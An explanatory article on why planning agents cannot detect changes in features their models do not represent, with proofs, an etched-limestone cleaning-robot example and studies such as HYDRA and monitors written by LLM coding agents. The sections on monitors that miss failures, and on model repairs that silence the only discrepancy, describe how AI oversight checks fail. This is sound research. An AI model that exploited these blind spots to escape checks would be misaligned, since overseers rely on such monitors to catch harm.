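# Why agents cannot detect novelty that lies outside their representational vocabulary

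## How a planning agent notices that the world has changed

A planning agent is a program or robot that decides what to do by predicting where its actions will lead. It searches a model of its surroundings for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, then carries the sequence out. The world often changes in the meantime, as when a door closes or someone moves an object. Researchers in automated planning have therefore built agents that compare their predictions with their observations while they act, and treat a mismatch as a sign of change. The comparison covers the properties in the model, but it may or may not also reveal changes in properties the model lacks. This matters for AI safety as well as for planning, because an agent can damage something that nobody thought to put in its model.

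### Planning models and what they leave out

A planning model describes the world as a set of features, and describes each action by what it requires and what it changes. In the standard textbook version, given in Ghallab, Nau and Traverso's *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (2024), the features are state variables, and a state assigns a value to each one. In the book's main example, robots move containers around a harbour, and loc(r1) = d1 means that robot r1 is at dock d1. The preconditions for moving a robot from dock d to dock d′ are that a road joins the two docks, the robot is at d, and d′ is empty. The effects are that the robot is at d′, d is empty, and d′ is occupied.

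The model is a triple (S, A, γ), where S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, and γ is a function that gives the state γ(s, a) that follows when the agent performs action a in state s. To compute γ(s, a), the planner gives each variable named in the effects of a its new value and copies every other variable from s. For example, when r1 drives to another dock, the containers stay in their piles. Without this default, a modeller would have to list everything that each action leaves unchanged. The convention goes back to STRIPS, a planner that researchers at SRI in California built for a robot around 1970.

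The default applies only to variables in the agent's model. A property of the world is a *represented feature* if the model has a variable or predicate for it, and an *unrepresented feature* otherwise. The harbour model has no variable for the wear on the roads, so γ neither changes the wear nor keeps it constant. A sensor might still register the wear. For example, a camera on r1 could photograph a cracked road every day, but no state would include the cracks.

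Every model leaves out features of the world, most of them on purpose. Ghallab and colleagues give the example of taking a book from a shelf. Someone planning to fetch the book considers which shelf it is on and whether a hand is free, but ignores the gap beside the book where the fingers will go. Detailed models are hard to write, often need information the agent lacks at planning time, and make the search much slower. Nau, in *Lecture slides for Automated Planning*, accordingly describes a planning model as an abstraction that covers only what the planner needs to reason about.

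Other omissions are accidental. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar argue in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* that an open environment cannot be described perfectly, however much design effort or training data is available. They cite two old problems in artificial intelligence. Nobody can list every condition an action depends on (the qualification problem) or all its indirect consequences (the ramification problem). Simulators have the same problems because designers build them too. A model that was once adequate may also become outdated when its environment changes. Nau (2025) notes in *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, a set of lecture slides for the textbook, that hand-written models are sensitive to their writers' initial assumptions.

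### Predict, observe, compare

The simplest planning models assume that the world changes only when the agent acts and that each action has one certain outcome. Few real environments are like that, so an agent needs a way to check its plan during execution. Soon after STRIPS was introduced, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) described a robot that used STRIPS to plan a sequence of actions and a companion program, PLANEX, to supervise their execution.

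Molineaux, Klenk and Aha introduced a more elaborate descendant, *goal-driven autonomy*, in 2010 for agents that may need to change their goals as well as their plans. In one standard example, a naval convoy is delivering equipment when an escort vessel spots an unknown contact. The agent must choose between turning back and holding the convoy while the escorts investigate. Replanning the route would not be enough, because the original goal may no longer be the right one.

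The design rests on two terms. An *expectation* is a value or condition on represented features that the agent predicts will hold during or after an action. A *discrepancy* is a mismatch between an expectation and what the agent observes. Dannenhauer, Muñoz-Avila and Cox (2020), in *Expectations for agents with goal-driven autonomy*, set out the cycle that an agent repeats as it acts:

1. It compares its observations with its expectations and collects any discrepancies.
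2. It generates an explanation of what could have caused them.
3. It formulates one or more new goals in response.
4. It selects a goal to pursue, which may be the old one.

Suppose the agent has switched on a beacon and expects activated(beacon5). If it observes deactivated(beacon5) instead, it might explain the discrepancy as a fault in the beacon and adopt the goal of switching it on again. If the agent finds no discrepancy, it does not run the other three steps. The first step uses a general method called *expectation-based detection*, in which the agent raises an alarm when discrepancies are larger or more frequent than its model allows. If the model includes no chance or measurement error, a single discrepancy is enough to raise the alarm.

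The expectation and the observation that the agent compares are both expressed in the model's vocabulary. The planner derives the expectation from the effects of actions, which are assignments to state variables. For the observation, Dannenhauer and colleagues give the agent a separate sensing action for each condition in the model, which returns only whether that condition is true or false. Ghallab and colleagues similarly write, in a footnote to their simplest procedure for running a plan, that the observed state in the procedure is more likely an abstraction of what the agent observes, without the low-level details that planning does not need.

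McKenney and Ruml (2023), in *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*, dispute that an agent needs a separate apparatus for reasoning about goals. They gave a simulated navy ship the single aim of minimising cost and let it plan by sampling possible worlds, each with hidden submarines in different places. In 200 random worlds, the ship incurred lower costs than every rival strategy except one that could see all the submarines, and it began to patrol although nobody had programmed it to. Their objection concerns steps 3 and 4 of the cycle. The ship still has to revise its beliefs when observations contradict them, and McKenney and Ruml leave detecting and explaining discrepancies to its belief state, the set of worlds it considers possible. Those worlds differ in where the submarines are, but they are all described by the same features.

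### Kinds of expectation

Agents differ in how much they check. Muñoz-Avila, Dannenhauer and Reifsnyder (2019), in *Is Everything Going According to Plan?*, classify the main options.

| Kind of expectation | What the agent checks |
|---|---|
| Immediate | The effects of the last action and the preconditions of the next one |
| State | The whole predicted state, carried forward from the start of the plan |
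| Informed | The accumulated effects of all the actions so far, minus any that later actions undid |
| Goal regression | The smallest set of conditions that the rest of the plan needs in order to reach the goal |
| Goldilocks | The conditions that the rest of the plan needs in order to end with its accumulated effects in place, for use when the agent has a plan but no explicit goal |

If an opponent switches the beacon off three actions after the agent switched it on, an agent with immediate expectations has already stopped checking it and will finish its plan falsely believing that it succeeded. The other four kinds of expectations guarantee that the goal holds when the agent stops. However, full state expectations also flag mud far from the agent's path, which triggers unnecessary replanning.

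Dannenhauer and colleagues measured the difference in a simulated Martian landscape, where an agent had to make a signal by activating beacons, fires and flares, each with a 20 percent chance of failing whenever the agent acted. Over 1,000 random scenarios, agents with immediate expectations missed most of their goals. Agents with informed expectations reached all of them, with much less sensing than agents that rechecked everything they had ever seen. Sensing counted against an agent in these experiments, as it would for a physical robot, which uses power and time to sense. In a harsher version of the simulation, where agents could also verify the goal at the end, checking informed expectations every five actions instead of after every action cut average sensing from 9.6 to 3.2 percent of the maximum possible, and the agents still reached every goal. Results like these give designers a reason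 to have agents check fewer things, as long as success is measured by whether the agent reaches its goal.

For numeric features, exact predictions would raise constant false alarms. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues describe bounded expectations, in which the agent predicts an interval instead of a single value. If the fuel level is between l and u, and driving a distance d burns f(d), the agent expects the level after the drive to be between l − f(d) and u − f(d). A reading outside that interval is a discrepancy. The same method works for battery charge and travel time.

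Expectation checking is still used. Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha (2026), in *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle*, tested it on a simulated rescue boat that collects tsunami survivors. Waves can knock some of them overboard on the way back. When the boat unloads at its base, it compares the people it should be carrying with the people it delivers, and a shortfall can prompt a new goal of going back to search. When time was unlimited and waves covered at least a tenth of the grid, boats that adopted this goal saved many more people than boats that did not. The designers write the expectations into the definitions of the actions, which lets them specify the effects that matter most, and the boat can detect that a passenger is missing because they gave it a list of passengers.

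An agent can also have expectations about its own reasoning, called *metacognitive expectations*. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that stops much sooner than its model predicts because its brakes have developed a fault. The car detects the discrepancy but cannot explain it. This violates the metacognitive expectation that every discrepancy should receive an explanation, which triggers a diagnosis of the car's model. The car comes close to concluding that its model is missing something, but the process starts with a discrepancy in a feature the model already represents, and a human expert has to supply the expectation.

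### Novelty and negative side effects

Researchers use the word novelty for changes that an agent's model did not allow for, but they differ on which changes count. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) study agents that are built on large language models and work through the command line. They define environmental novelty as a change that breaks an assumption behind a successful strategy while the task stays the same, such as a folder the agent used to write to becoming read-only. On one set of 140 tasks, such changes lowered the average success rate of seven models from 84 to 53 percent, and the agents often saw evidence of the change without working out its cause.

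Singh and colleagues kept a changed task only if the old solution failed on it. That is sensible for a study of recovery, but it excludes any change that leaves the agent's task as easy as before. A broader definition of *novelty* includes any change in the world that makes the agent's model wrong or incomplete, whether or not the agent performs worse. Novelty is relative to the agent, since the same change may contradict one agent's model and fit another's. Some novelties are imperceptible, meaning that nothing new appears in the agent's observations.

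A *negative side effect* is an undesirable effect of an agent's actions that is not included in its model or objective. Saisubramanian and colleagues cite a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. It was doing its job, perhaps optimally, given the information it had.

Saisubramanian and colleagues distinguish observing a side effect from recognising it as harmful. A robot may detect that it has scratched a wall but have no information that people dislike scratches. The agent does not observe some other side effects at all. Side effects that stop the agent from finishing its task are easier to identify, while those that do not interfere with the task are typically hard to foresee during design.

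### A cleaning robot and a new floor

An invented case brings these ideas together. A robot cleans a corridor in an office building every night. Its model has four kinds of represented feature: the robot's position, its battery charge in percent, whether each square of floor is clean or dirty, and the travel time since it left its dock. The route is a loop of forty squares that begins and ends at the dock. On each square the robot performs one action, which scrubs the square q with detergent and rolls the robot on to the next square, q′:

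```
scrub(q, q′)
  pre: position = q, battery ≥ 1
  eff: floor(q) ← clean, position ← q′,
       battery ← battery − 1, time ← time + 24 seconds
```

The robot uses full state expectations, the most demanding kind in the table above, with bounds on the two numerical features. A full battery reads between 96 and 100 percent, so after forty squares the robot expects a reading between 56 and 60. Forty squares at 24 seconds each take 16 minutes, and the designers allow a minute either way.

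For years the corridor had ceramic tiles, which the detergent did not affect. Then the building's owners install a polished limestone floor, and the slightly acidic detergent etches it a tiny amount with each scrub. The model has no variable for floor damage because scrubbing never damaged the old tiles. The new floor is a novelty because scrubbing now has an effect that the model omits, and the etching is a negative side effect.

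An ordinary run in the first week after the change ends like this:

| Represented feature | What the robot expects | What the robot observes |
|---|---|---|
| Position | At the dock | At the dock |
| Battery | 56 to 60 percent | 58 percent |
| Floor cleanliness | All forty squares clean | All forty squares clean |
| Travel time | 15 to 17 minutes | 16 minutes 10 seconds |

The comparison shows no discrepancy, so the robot has nothing to explain and no reason to change its goal. The next night it scrubs the same forty squares with the same detergent.

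## The argument that changes in untracked features cannot be detected

The cleaning robot missed the etching although it checked every represented feature on every run. If the etching has no effect on those features, no detector that reads only those features can find it, not even a statistical test that looks for slow trends across hundreds of runs. A short proof establishes this for every such detector, given three assumptions.

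### The premises and the proof

The *representation map* is the function from full world states to the values of the features the agent represents. Two world states that map to the same values look identical to the agent. For example, a corridor of intact limestone and one of etched limestone look identical to the robot if its position, its battery charge, its travel time and the cleanliness of the floor are the same in both.

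Write zₜ for the values of the represented features at step t, and aₜ for the action the agent takes next. The *represented history* up to step t is the sequence hₜ = (z₀, a₀, z₁, a₁, …, zₜ). Let P₀ give the probabilities of events in a world where the change has not happened, and P₁ their probabilities in a world where it has. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The detector decides whether to raise an alarm from the represented history alone.
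2. The agent chooses each action from the represented history alone.
3. The change does not affect the distribution of the first represented features, z₀. For every represented history and every action, it does not affect the distribution of the next represented features either: P₁(zₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ) = P₀(zₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ).
4. Whole represented histories therefore have the same distribution with and without the change.
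5. The detector is therefore exactly as likely to raise an alarm when the change has happened as when it has not.

Steps 1 to 3 are assumptions. The agent and the detector may also use random numbers, as long as they are unrelated to the change. A *trace* is any effect of an unrepresented feature on the distribution of the represented features, including rewards and human feedback, so step 3 is equivalent to assuming that the change leaves no trace.

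Step 4 follows by induction on the length of the history. Histories of length zero contain only z₀, which has the same distribution in both worlds by premise 3. For longer histories, the probability splits into three factors:

```
P(hₜ₊₁) = P(hₜ) × P(aₜ | hₜ) × P(zₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)
```

If the claim holds up to step t, the first factor is the same in both worlds. The second is the same by premise 2, because an agent with the same history chooses each action with the same probability in both worlds. The third is the same by premise 3. The product is therefore the same, so the claim holds at step t + 1.

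For step 5, let A be the set of represented histories on which the detector raises an alarm. The detector's *hit rate*, the chance of an alarm when the change has happened, is P₁(A). Its *false-alarm rate*, the chance of an alarm when the change has not happened, is P₀(A). These are equal by step 4. The proof does not depend on how the detector works, so it applies to a fixed threshold, a neural network and a person reading the robot's log.

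Comparing recent runs with old ones does not help either. P₀ can describe three years in a corridor that keeps its ceramic tiles, and P₁ three years in a corridor where the owners lay limestone after the second year. Under the premises, the agent's records from the two corridors have the same distribution, so any differences between early and late runs also have the same distribution.

Versions of this proof are standard in the theory of reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from trial and error. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) uses one to show how much data any learning algorithm needs. It compares two environments that differ only in how actions change the state. The difference between the two distributions of histories is a sum over states and actions. Each term is the expected number of times the agent tries that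 action in that state, multiplied by the difference between the environments in what happens next. The agent's decision rule cancels out. If every one-step difference is zero, so is the sum, even if the agent decides when to stop collecting data based on what it has seen.

The sum also shows why premise 3 covers every action. An action the agent never takes adds nothing to the sum, even if it would have revealed the change, so for an agent with fixed habits, premise 3 needs to hold only for the actions it takes. Requiring it for all actions means that the agent also cannot find the change by experimenting.

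Darwiche Domingues and colleagues assume that the agent observes the full state, so what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Represented features rarely have this property, because unrepresented features can carry information from one step to the next. Premise 3 therefore conditions on the whole represented history.

Engineers who diagnose faults in machines use a version of this argument without probabilities. According to *Distributed Analysis for Diagnosability in Concurrent Systems* (2015), a fault is not diagnosable if two endless runs of a system produce the same sequence of observable actions and only one of them contains the fault.

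The argument also applies to systems that predict but do not plan. Suppose a bank's model estimates the risk of default from loan applications, and a recession makes the same kinds of applicants default more often. The applications look the same as before, so the bank's data contain no sign of the change until the defaults come in. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports tests of this kind of change in two domains, in which every monitoring statistic showed exactly zero change in every time window. This result was guaranteed, because each statistic was calculated from the input features alone. The tests confirm that the monitoring software behaves as the theory requires, but do not show how often real changes are of this kind.

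### A bound for changes that leave some trace

Premise 3 requires the two distributions to match exactly. A more general result uses the *total variation distance* to limit how well a detector can do when they differ. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If a battery reading below 57 percent occurs on 10 percent of nights in one corridor and 16 percent in another, the distance is at least 0.06, and it is larger if some other event shows a wider gap. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when some event has probability 1 under one distribution and 0 under the other.

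For any detector that reads only the represented history,

```
hit rate ≤ false-alarm rate + TV(P₁, P₀)
```

where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of represented histories. The proof takes one line. "The detector raises an alarm" is itself an event, so the gap between its probabilities in the two worlds cannot exceed the largest gap for any event. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, state the bound for programs that check their own execution, and note that it covers everything a monitor receives, including reference records from normal runs.

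*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) gives an example from a different field, in which a university uses software to identify AI-written essays and requires a false-alarm rate below 1 percent for every student. If one student's writing is at a distance of 0.05 from AI-generated text, the software can catch at most 6 percent of AI-written essays, whatever method it uses.

The bound is also the best possible, because some test always achieves the full gap. Lecture notes from UMass give the equivalent result for errors, which is that the lowest possible sum of a test's false alarm rate and miss rate is 1 minus the total variation distance. When the distance is zero, the two rates add up to at least 1, so no test does better than ignoring the data and raising an alarm at random.

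### The cleaning robot with no trace

Suppose that the etching has no effect on the robot's battery use, travel time or cleanliness readings. The designers add a test for subtle changes in the battery reading at the end of each run. On the ceramic floor, these readings average 58 percent with a standard deviation of 1 point. The test averages the readings over a number of nights and raises an alarm if the average differs from 58 percent by more than a threshold, which is set so that chance alone would trigger the alarm 5 percent of the time.

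| Nights averaged | Shift in the mean reading that the test catches 80 percent of the time | Chance of an alarm on ceramic | Chance of an alarm on etched limestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 points | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| 25 | 0.56 points | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| 400 | 0.14 points | 5 percent | 5 percent |

More data makes the test much more sensitive to changes in battery use but no more sensitive to the etching, because the etching does not change the mean reading.

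Running the one-night test every night may appear to solve the problem. If the nights are independent, the chance of at least one alarm in 100 nights is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 percent, so the robot will almost certainly raise an alarm on the limestone within a few months. But it is just as likely to raise one on the ceramic tiles, and the alarm gives nobody a reason to inspect the floor. Suppose a manager who has not seen the corridor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the owners have replaced the tiles. After an alarm, the probability is

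```
(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.10
```

which is what it was before.

### Novelty in the world, in the observations and in the agent

The proof treats the world and the agent's record of it as separate. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) builds a general vocabulary on the same separation, and Boult and Scheirer (2024) edited a book of the same title. The 2021 framework has three levels. The world's state is a long list of numbers, which a *perceptual operator* turns into an observation, usually a shorter list. The agent combines the observation with its internal state to reach a new internal state and choose an action. The perceptual operator includes the sensors and any processing outside the agent, and the agent has no other access to the world.

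Boult and colleagues define a kind of novelty at each level:

- *World novelty* is a world state that differs by more than a set threshold from every world state the agent has experienced. In general, only an oracle with access to the true states can identify it.
- *Observation novelty* is a world state whose observation differs by more than a threshold from every earlier observation.
- *Agent novelty* is an observation that the agent cannot match to any of its internal states, or that it assigns to a state reserved for novelty. If the agent matches the observation to the wrong familiar state, there is no agent novelty.

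The framework's most useful terms combine these. *Imperceptible novelty* is world novelty without observation novelty. *Ignored novelty* is novelty in the world or the observation that produces no agent novelty. On an ordinary night, the etched floor is a novelty that is both imperceptible and ignored. On the one night in twenty when the battery test happens to raise an alarm, the novelty is still imperceptible, and the alarm is correct only by chance.

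Boult and colleagues illustrate the framework with CartPole, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top. The world state includes gravity, the masses of the cart and pole, and the force of a push. The agent observes only the position and velocity of the cart and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. To compare two worlds, they start both from the same observed state, apply the same action, and measure how far apart the next observations are. A change in gravity makes the pole fall at a different speed, so it counts as an observation novelty by this measure even though the agent has no gravity sensor.

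They then imagine a second cart that the agent cannot observe and that never affects the first. Any change to the second cart is an imperceptible novelty, because the worlds differ while the observations stay the same. Such a change also satisfies premise 3. Gravity is also absent from the observations, but unlike the second cart, it affects something that is present in them. Boult and colleagues' CartPole experiments all concern changes that, like a change in gravity, affect something the agent observes.

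Imperceptible novelty is slightly broader than change that leaves no trace. Because the definitions use thresholds, an evaluator who compares single observations could classify a very small shift as imperceptible even though a test on thousands of observations would detect it. The CartPole measure also covers only the actions of an agent that was optimal in the old world, so a change could score zero and still be detectable if the agent acted differently. The proof applies only when the difference is exactly zero for every available action.

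The framework separates the harm a novelty does from its visibility. *Regret* is the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best action. World regret is based on the full state of the world, while observation regret compares the agent with the best that any agent could do on the observed data. The two are equal in ordinary CartPole but can differ if, for example, an invisible pendulum above the pole sometimes hits it. On the limestone floor, world regret is high if the evaluator's measure of loss includes damage to the stone, but observation regret is zero because scrubbing a dirty square is the best action given the robot's data.

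Boult and colleagues call a novelty a *nuisance* when the two kinds of regret disagree significantly, and recommend that evaluations avoid such cases or at least account for them. This is reasonable for a fair test, since an agent should not lose marks for missing something it could not observe. But the two kinds of regret disagree precisely when an agent has negative side effects on features it does not represent, so a benchmark that leaves out these cases could give an agent a high score for handling novelty without measuring this kind of harm.

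Whether a change is novel or imperceptible depends on the agent. In an example from *NovelGym* (2024), a simulated environment for testing agents on novelties, the layout of a room flips. This is a novelty for an agent that navigates by assuming a fixed layout, but it may not be for one that measures distances with a laser scanner. Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023), in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, object that agent-relative definitions make it impossible to compare two agents on the same novelty unless they have had identical experiences. They define novelty as a difference between two environments, which can exist even if the observations do not change. Their definition makes agents easier to compare, but it does not determine whether a particular agent could notice the difference. The proof needs the agent-relative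 definition because a change that is imperceptible to one robot may be obvious to another with better sensors.

*Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer, 2025) merges the three levels into one general kind of space and restates the limit in terms of hypotheses. A set of hypotheses is *observationally equivalent* if the observations cannot confirm or rule out any one of them. "The floor is ceramic" and "the floor is limestone and the detergent is etching it" are observationally equivalent for the robot. The robot can still use its data to distinguish this pair from other hypotheses, such as a failing battery, so it can correctly reject many explanations without getting any closer to knowing which floor it is on.

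### Never sensed, discarded, or not monitored

An agent can miss a change for three reasons that are easy to confuse, and the proof does not apply to all of them.

| Case | Example in the corridor | Does the proof apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Never sensed | The robot has no sensor that responds to etching | Yes, to every detector that relies on the robot's own data |
| Sensed but discarded | A camera photographs the dull patches, but the software reduces each picture to "clean" or "dirty" | Yes, to detectors that read the model's features; no, to a detector that reads the pictures |
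| Represented but not monitored | The model has a variable for the floor's shine, but no check uses it | No |

In the discarded case, the robot has the information and then deletes it. How the framework of Boult and colleagues classifies this depends on where the agent begins. The etching is imperceptible if the software that simplifies the pictures belongs to the perceptual operator, but it is an observation novelty that the agent ignores if that software is part of the agent. The second description is more useful to an engineer because it shows that the robot could detect the etching without new hardware.

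When a feature is represented but not monitored, the represented history contains evidence of the change, so premise 3 fails. The agents with immediate expectations that stopped checking their beacons had this problem. The total variation bound still limits the existing checks, but only with respect to the features those checks use. A designer can raise that limit by checking more of the record.

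Cao and colleagues found that this kind of gap is common in programs written by AI. They asked agents built on language models to write programs for five tasks, including arcade games and a simulated web service, and checks to report when something the program relied on was no longer true. They then changed the environments in ways that made many of the programs lose more than half their performance. The checks written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, missed between 52 and 89 percent of these failures in four of the five tasks and caught all eight in the fifth.

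One program played Seaquest, a game in which a submarine rescues divers. It checked that reaching a diver added one to the number on board. After a change that made divers swim away, the submarine never reached one, so the check had nothing to test and raised no alarm while rescues fell to zero. The program's records already contained the number of rescues. When Cao and colleagues added checks on 32 randomly chosen statistics from those records, the share of failures missed in Seaquest fell from about half to 4 percent. In a separate experiment, they told Codex that only a broken check would call it back to fix the program. It then wrote checks that missed 6 percent of failures, compared with 69 percent without that information.

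The size of the gap is uncertain. Five of the changes caused 187 of the 295 Seaquest failures in the main experiment, and the 52 percent figure for that game has a 95 percent interval from 32 to 71 percent. Three open-weight models still missed most failures on another task after receiving the same explanation as Codex. Even so, the experiments show that many missed changes are not caused by the limits of representation.

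In the same study, the program had to compile a daily report in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web applications. Cao and colleagues ran a general-purpose monitor that learned the normal ranges of various statistics from earlier runs. It missed 61 percent of the failures because the changes affected formats, identities and nested data that it did not record. More data of the same kind would not have captured these changes. When Codex had access to the purpose of the checks, it caught every failure by comparing answers from independent requests, using information the monitor had discarded.

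### Where the premises stop applying

The proof is valid, so any dispute about its importance must concern the premises. Premise 3 is the most demanding. Etched stone might be rougher than polished stone, which would make the robot's brushes draw slightly more power. The distance between the two distributions would then be greater than zero, and the bound would allow a detector to work. A difference too small to notice in one night could also add up over hundreds of nights. The proof does not show how often real changes leave traces, or how large the traces are.

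Premise 1 excludes outside help. A cleaner who sees dull patches on the limestone can report them without using the robot's data. People can use such observations to find what researchers call *blind spots*, situations that the agent treats as familiar even though its usual action is unacceptable in some of them. If the cleaner's report enters the robot's log as feedback, the etching leaves a trace in the represented history.

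Premise 2 can also fail if something other than the represented history influences the agent's actions. Suppose a technician sometimes drives the robot by remote control and starts steering around the damaged squares. The log would then contain unusual movements, and a detector could detect them even though the robot has no concept of damage.

An agent might also conclude on general grounds that its model is incomplete, though whether it can reason about concepts it lacks is a separate question. Such a belief is consistent with the proof. But if the robot bases the belief only on its represented history, the belief will be equally strong on ceramic and on limestone, so it gives the robot no reason to stop scrubbing one floor but not the other.

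## The reply that missing features show up as errors and contradictions

The proof that an agent cannot detect an untracked change applies only when the change has no effect on anything the agent represents. Few physical properties are that isolated. A damaged floor has different friction, a worn bearing draws more power, and people treat a machine differently after it annoys them. An agent that represents position, time, energy and reward can therefore detect the effects of many properties it has no variable for. Astronomers found Neptune this way in 1846, by working out what could be pulling Uranus off its predicted path.

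If this reply is right, an agent does not need a variable for everything that matters, as long as it can take three steps. The easiest is to notice that its predictions are failing. It must then realise that something is missing from its model and find out what.

### Why a missing feature causes errors

Most planning and learning methods assume the *Markov property*, which means the current state and action contain everything that helps predict the next state. A missing feature can break this assumption, because two situations that look the same to the agent may behave differently.

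Suppose a delivery robot represents whether a door is open or closed, but not whether it is locked. Someone locks the door on half the days. The robot's first push of the day works half the time, so its model gives every push a 50 percent chance. After a failed push, the robot still represents itself as being in front of a closed door, so the model's prediction stays the same, but the second push always fails too. The model predicts that ten pushes in a row will all fail about once in 1,000 tries, but they all fail whenever the door is locked.

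In symbols, let z be the represented state, a the action, h the earlier history and u the unrepresented feature. If z and u together determine the chances of what happens next, then

```
P(z′ | h, z, a) = Σᵤ P(z′ | z, a, u) × P(u | h, z, a)
```

The first factor is the effect of u on the next represented state, and the second is what the history reveals about u. When u affects the outcome and the history carries information about u, using the history improves predictions beyond what any Markov model of the represented features can achieve. If u varies at random from step to step, the history doesn't improve predictions and the effect of u looks like noise, although the agent may still notice more noise than it expected.

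Rewards can conflict in the same way. If a delivery earns 1 point on some days and 0.5 on others, and nothing in the robot's state distinguishes the days, no function that assigns a fixed reward to each represented state fits the record. Advice conflicts when a person recommends different actions in two situations that look identical to the robot.

### What a small trace costs to detect

Suppose now that the etching of the limestone corridor does slow the cleaning robot by making its wheels slip a little. On the old tiles, travel time averaged 16 minutes with a standard deviation of 20 seconds. On the limestone, the average is 16 minutes 10 seconds from the first run, which is half a standard deviation higher.

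The robot's existing check is almost useless here. It raises an alarm when a run takes less than 15 or more than 17 minutes, which is three standard deviations either way. Chance alone produces such a run about once in 370 nights on the tiles and about once in 155 nights on the limestone.

A test on the average of many runs does better. The designers want a one-sided test that raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time and catches the change 90 percent of the time. The cut-off points of the normal distribution for these two rates are 1.645 and 1.282, so the number of runs needed is

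```
n = ((1.645 + 1.282) / 0.5)² = 34.3
```

or 35 in whole runs. The robot raises an alarm if those runs average more than 16 minutes 5.6 seconds. The total variation distance between the records from the two floors, which limits every possible detector, rises from 0.20 for one run to 0.86 for 35.

The reply is therefore correct about this case, since the robot can detect the change without any concept of etching. But by the time of the alarm, the robot has scrubbed every square 35 times with the wrong detergent, damaging the floor on each run. Fainter traces take far more runs to detect, because halving the effect quadruples the number needed.

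| Increase in average travel time | In standard deviations | Damaging runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1 | 9 |
| 10 seconds | 0.5 | 35 |
| 5 seconds | 0.25 | 138 |
| 2 seconds | 0.1 | 857 |

These figures are optimistic in some respects. They assume that the slipping starts at full strength, whereas real etching would build up gradually. They also assume that the test begins on the night the floor changes. If the robot tests its runs in consecutive blocks of 35 and the owners replace the floor just after a block has started, the first full block on limestone ends 69 runs later. On the old tiles, the robot would have tested about ten blocks a year, with a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm each year. A test that needs dozens of repetitions also offers no protection against a harm that happens all at once, such as knocking over a vase.

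The alarm also doesn't identify the cause of the longer runs, which could be worn wheels, a weak motor or a new obstacle. The robot's response determines whether its model comes to include anything resembling floor damage.

### Repairs that adjust the existing model

Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023), in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*, built HYDRA, a design for planning agents that repair their own models. HYDRA has three monitors. One looks for objects of unknown type, one compares rewards with a neural network's predictions, and one compares each planned sequence of states with the sequence that actually occurred. This last comparison produces an inconsistency score:

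```
C = (1/n) Σᵢ γⁱ × distance(observed stateᵢ, expected stateᵢ)
```

Here n is the length of the sequence and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Small errors accumulate during a run, so the score gives later mismatches less weight. The designers set a threshold for each environment by hand.

When the score exceeds the threshold, HYDRA tries to repair its model by raising or lowering quantities in it by fixed amounts. It simulates the plan again in each altered model and searches for a small set of changes that brings the simulation close to what happened. In one experiment, Mohan and colleagues made the cart ten times heavier in a three-dimensional version of CartPole, the pole-balancing task. HYDRA's score on the task fell to about 40 percent of the maximum and recovered to nearly 100 percent in as few as six further attempts. A deep Q-network, which learns which actions earn rewards without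 building a model, fell to about 20 percent and had reached only about 40 percent after 300 attempts. One of HYDRA's repairs added exactly 9 to the cart's original mass of 1.

HYDRA can detect a change without failing at its task. In a crafting game based on Minecraft, Mohan and colleagues made the task easier by increasing the number of logs each tree yields, and HYDRA updated its model by the next episode. But when they roughly doubled gravity in the pole-balancing task, performance hardly changed and HYDRA made no repairs.

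These results support the claim that unobserved properties show up in an agent's predictions. HYDRA never observes the cart's mass but infers it from how the cart moves. But the mass was already a represented feature, because the designers had given it a variable and put it on a list of quantities that HYDRA may repair. Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that HYDRA cannot make any change outside this list, so it can adjust existing features but not add new ones.

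In the corridor, this kind of repair would hide the problem. If the designers let the cleaning robot adjust the time it allows for each square, it would respond to the alarm by raising that time from 24 to 24.25 seconds. Its predictions would fit again and the alarms would stop, but the robot would keep etching the floor. The new time would be accurate, but the change would remove the only discrepancy that could have led someone to the damage.

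HYDRA's reward monitor gives some idea of how much traces vary in strength. Mohan and colleagues tested it in Science Birds, a version of Angry Birds. They measured how well the error in predicted reward distinguished actions in changed games from actions in normal ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Change to the game | Score of the reward monitor |
|---|---|
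| Gravity stops affecting birds | 0.909 |
| A butterfly gives health to nearby pigs | 0.865 |
| A magician turns objects into pigs | 0.855 |
| A radioactive area kills birds | 0.764 |
| The blue bird splits into five | 0.546 |
| A new kind of block | 0.536 |
| A new orange bird | 0.536 |
| An object that teleports birds | 0.530 |
| A storm that pushes birds | 0.528 |

The low scores come from judging one action at a time, so they do not rule out detection from a longer record. If a score of 0.536 reflects a real difference and the errors are normally distributed, the changed games shift the average error by about 0.13 standard deviations. A test would then need more than 500 actions, by the same calculation as for the corridor. The monitor for unknown objects also missed the orange bird, classifying it as a red bird. HYDRA could still play the game, so neither its goal nor its score prompted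 a closer check.

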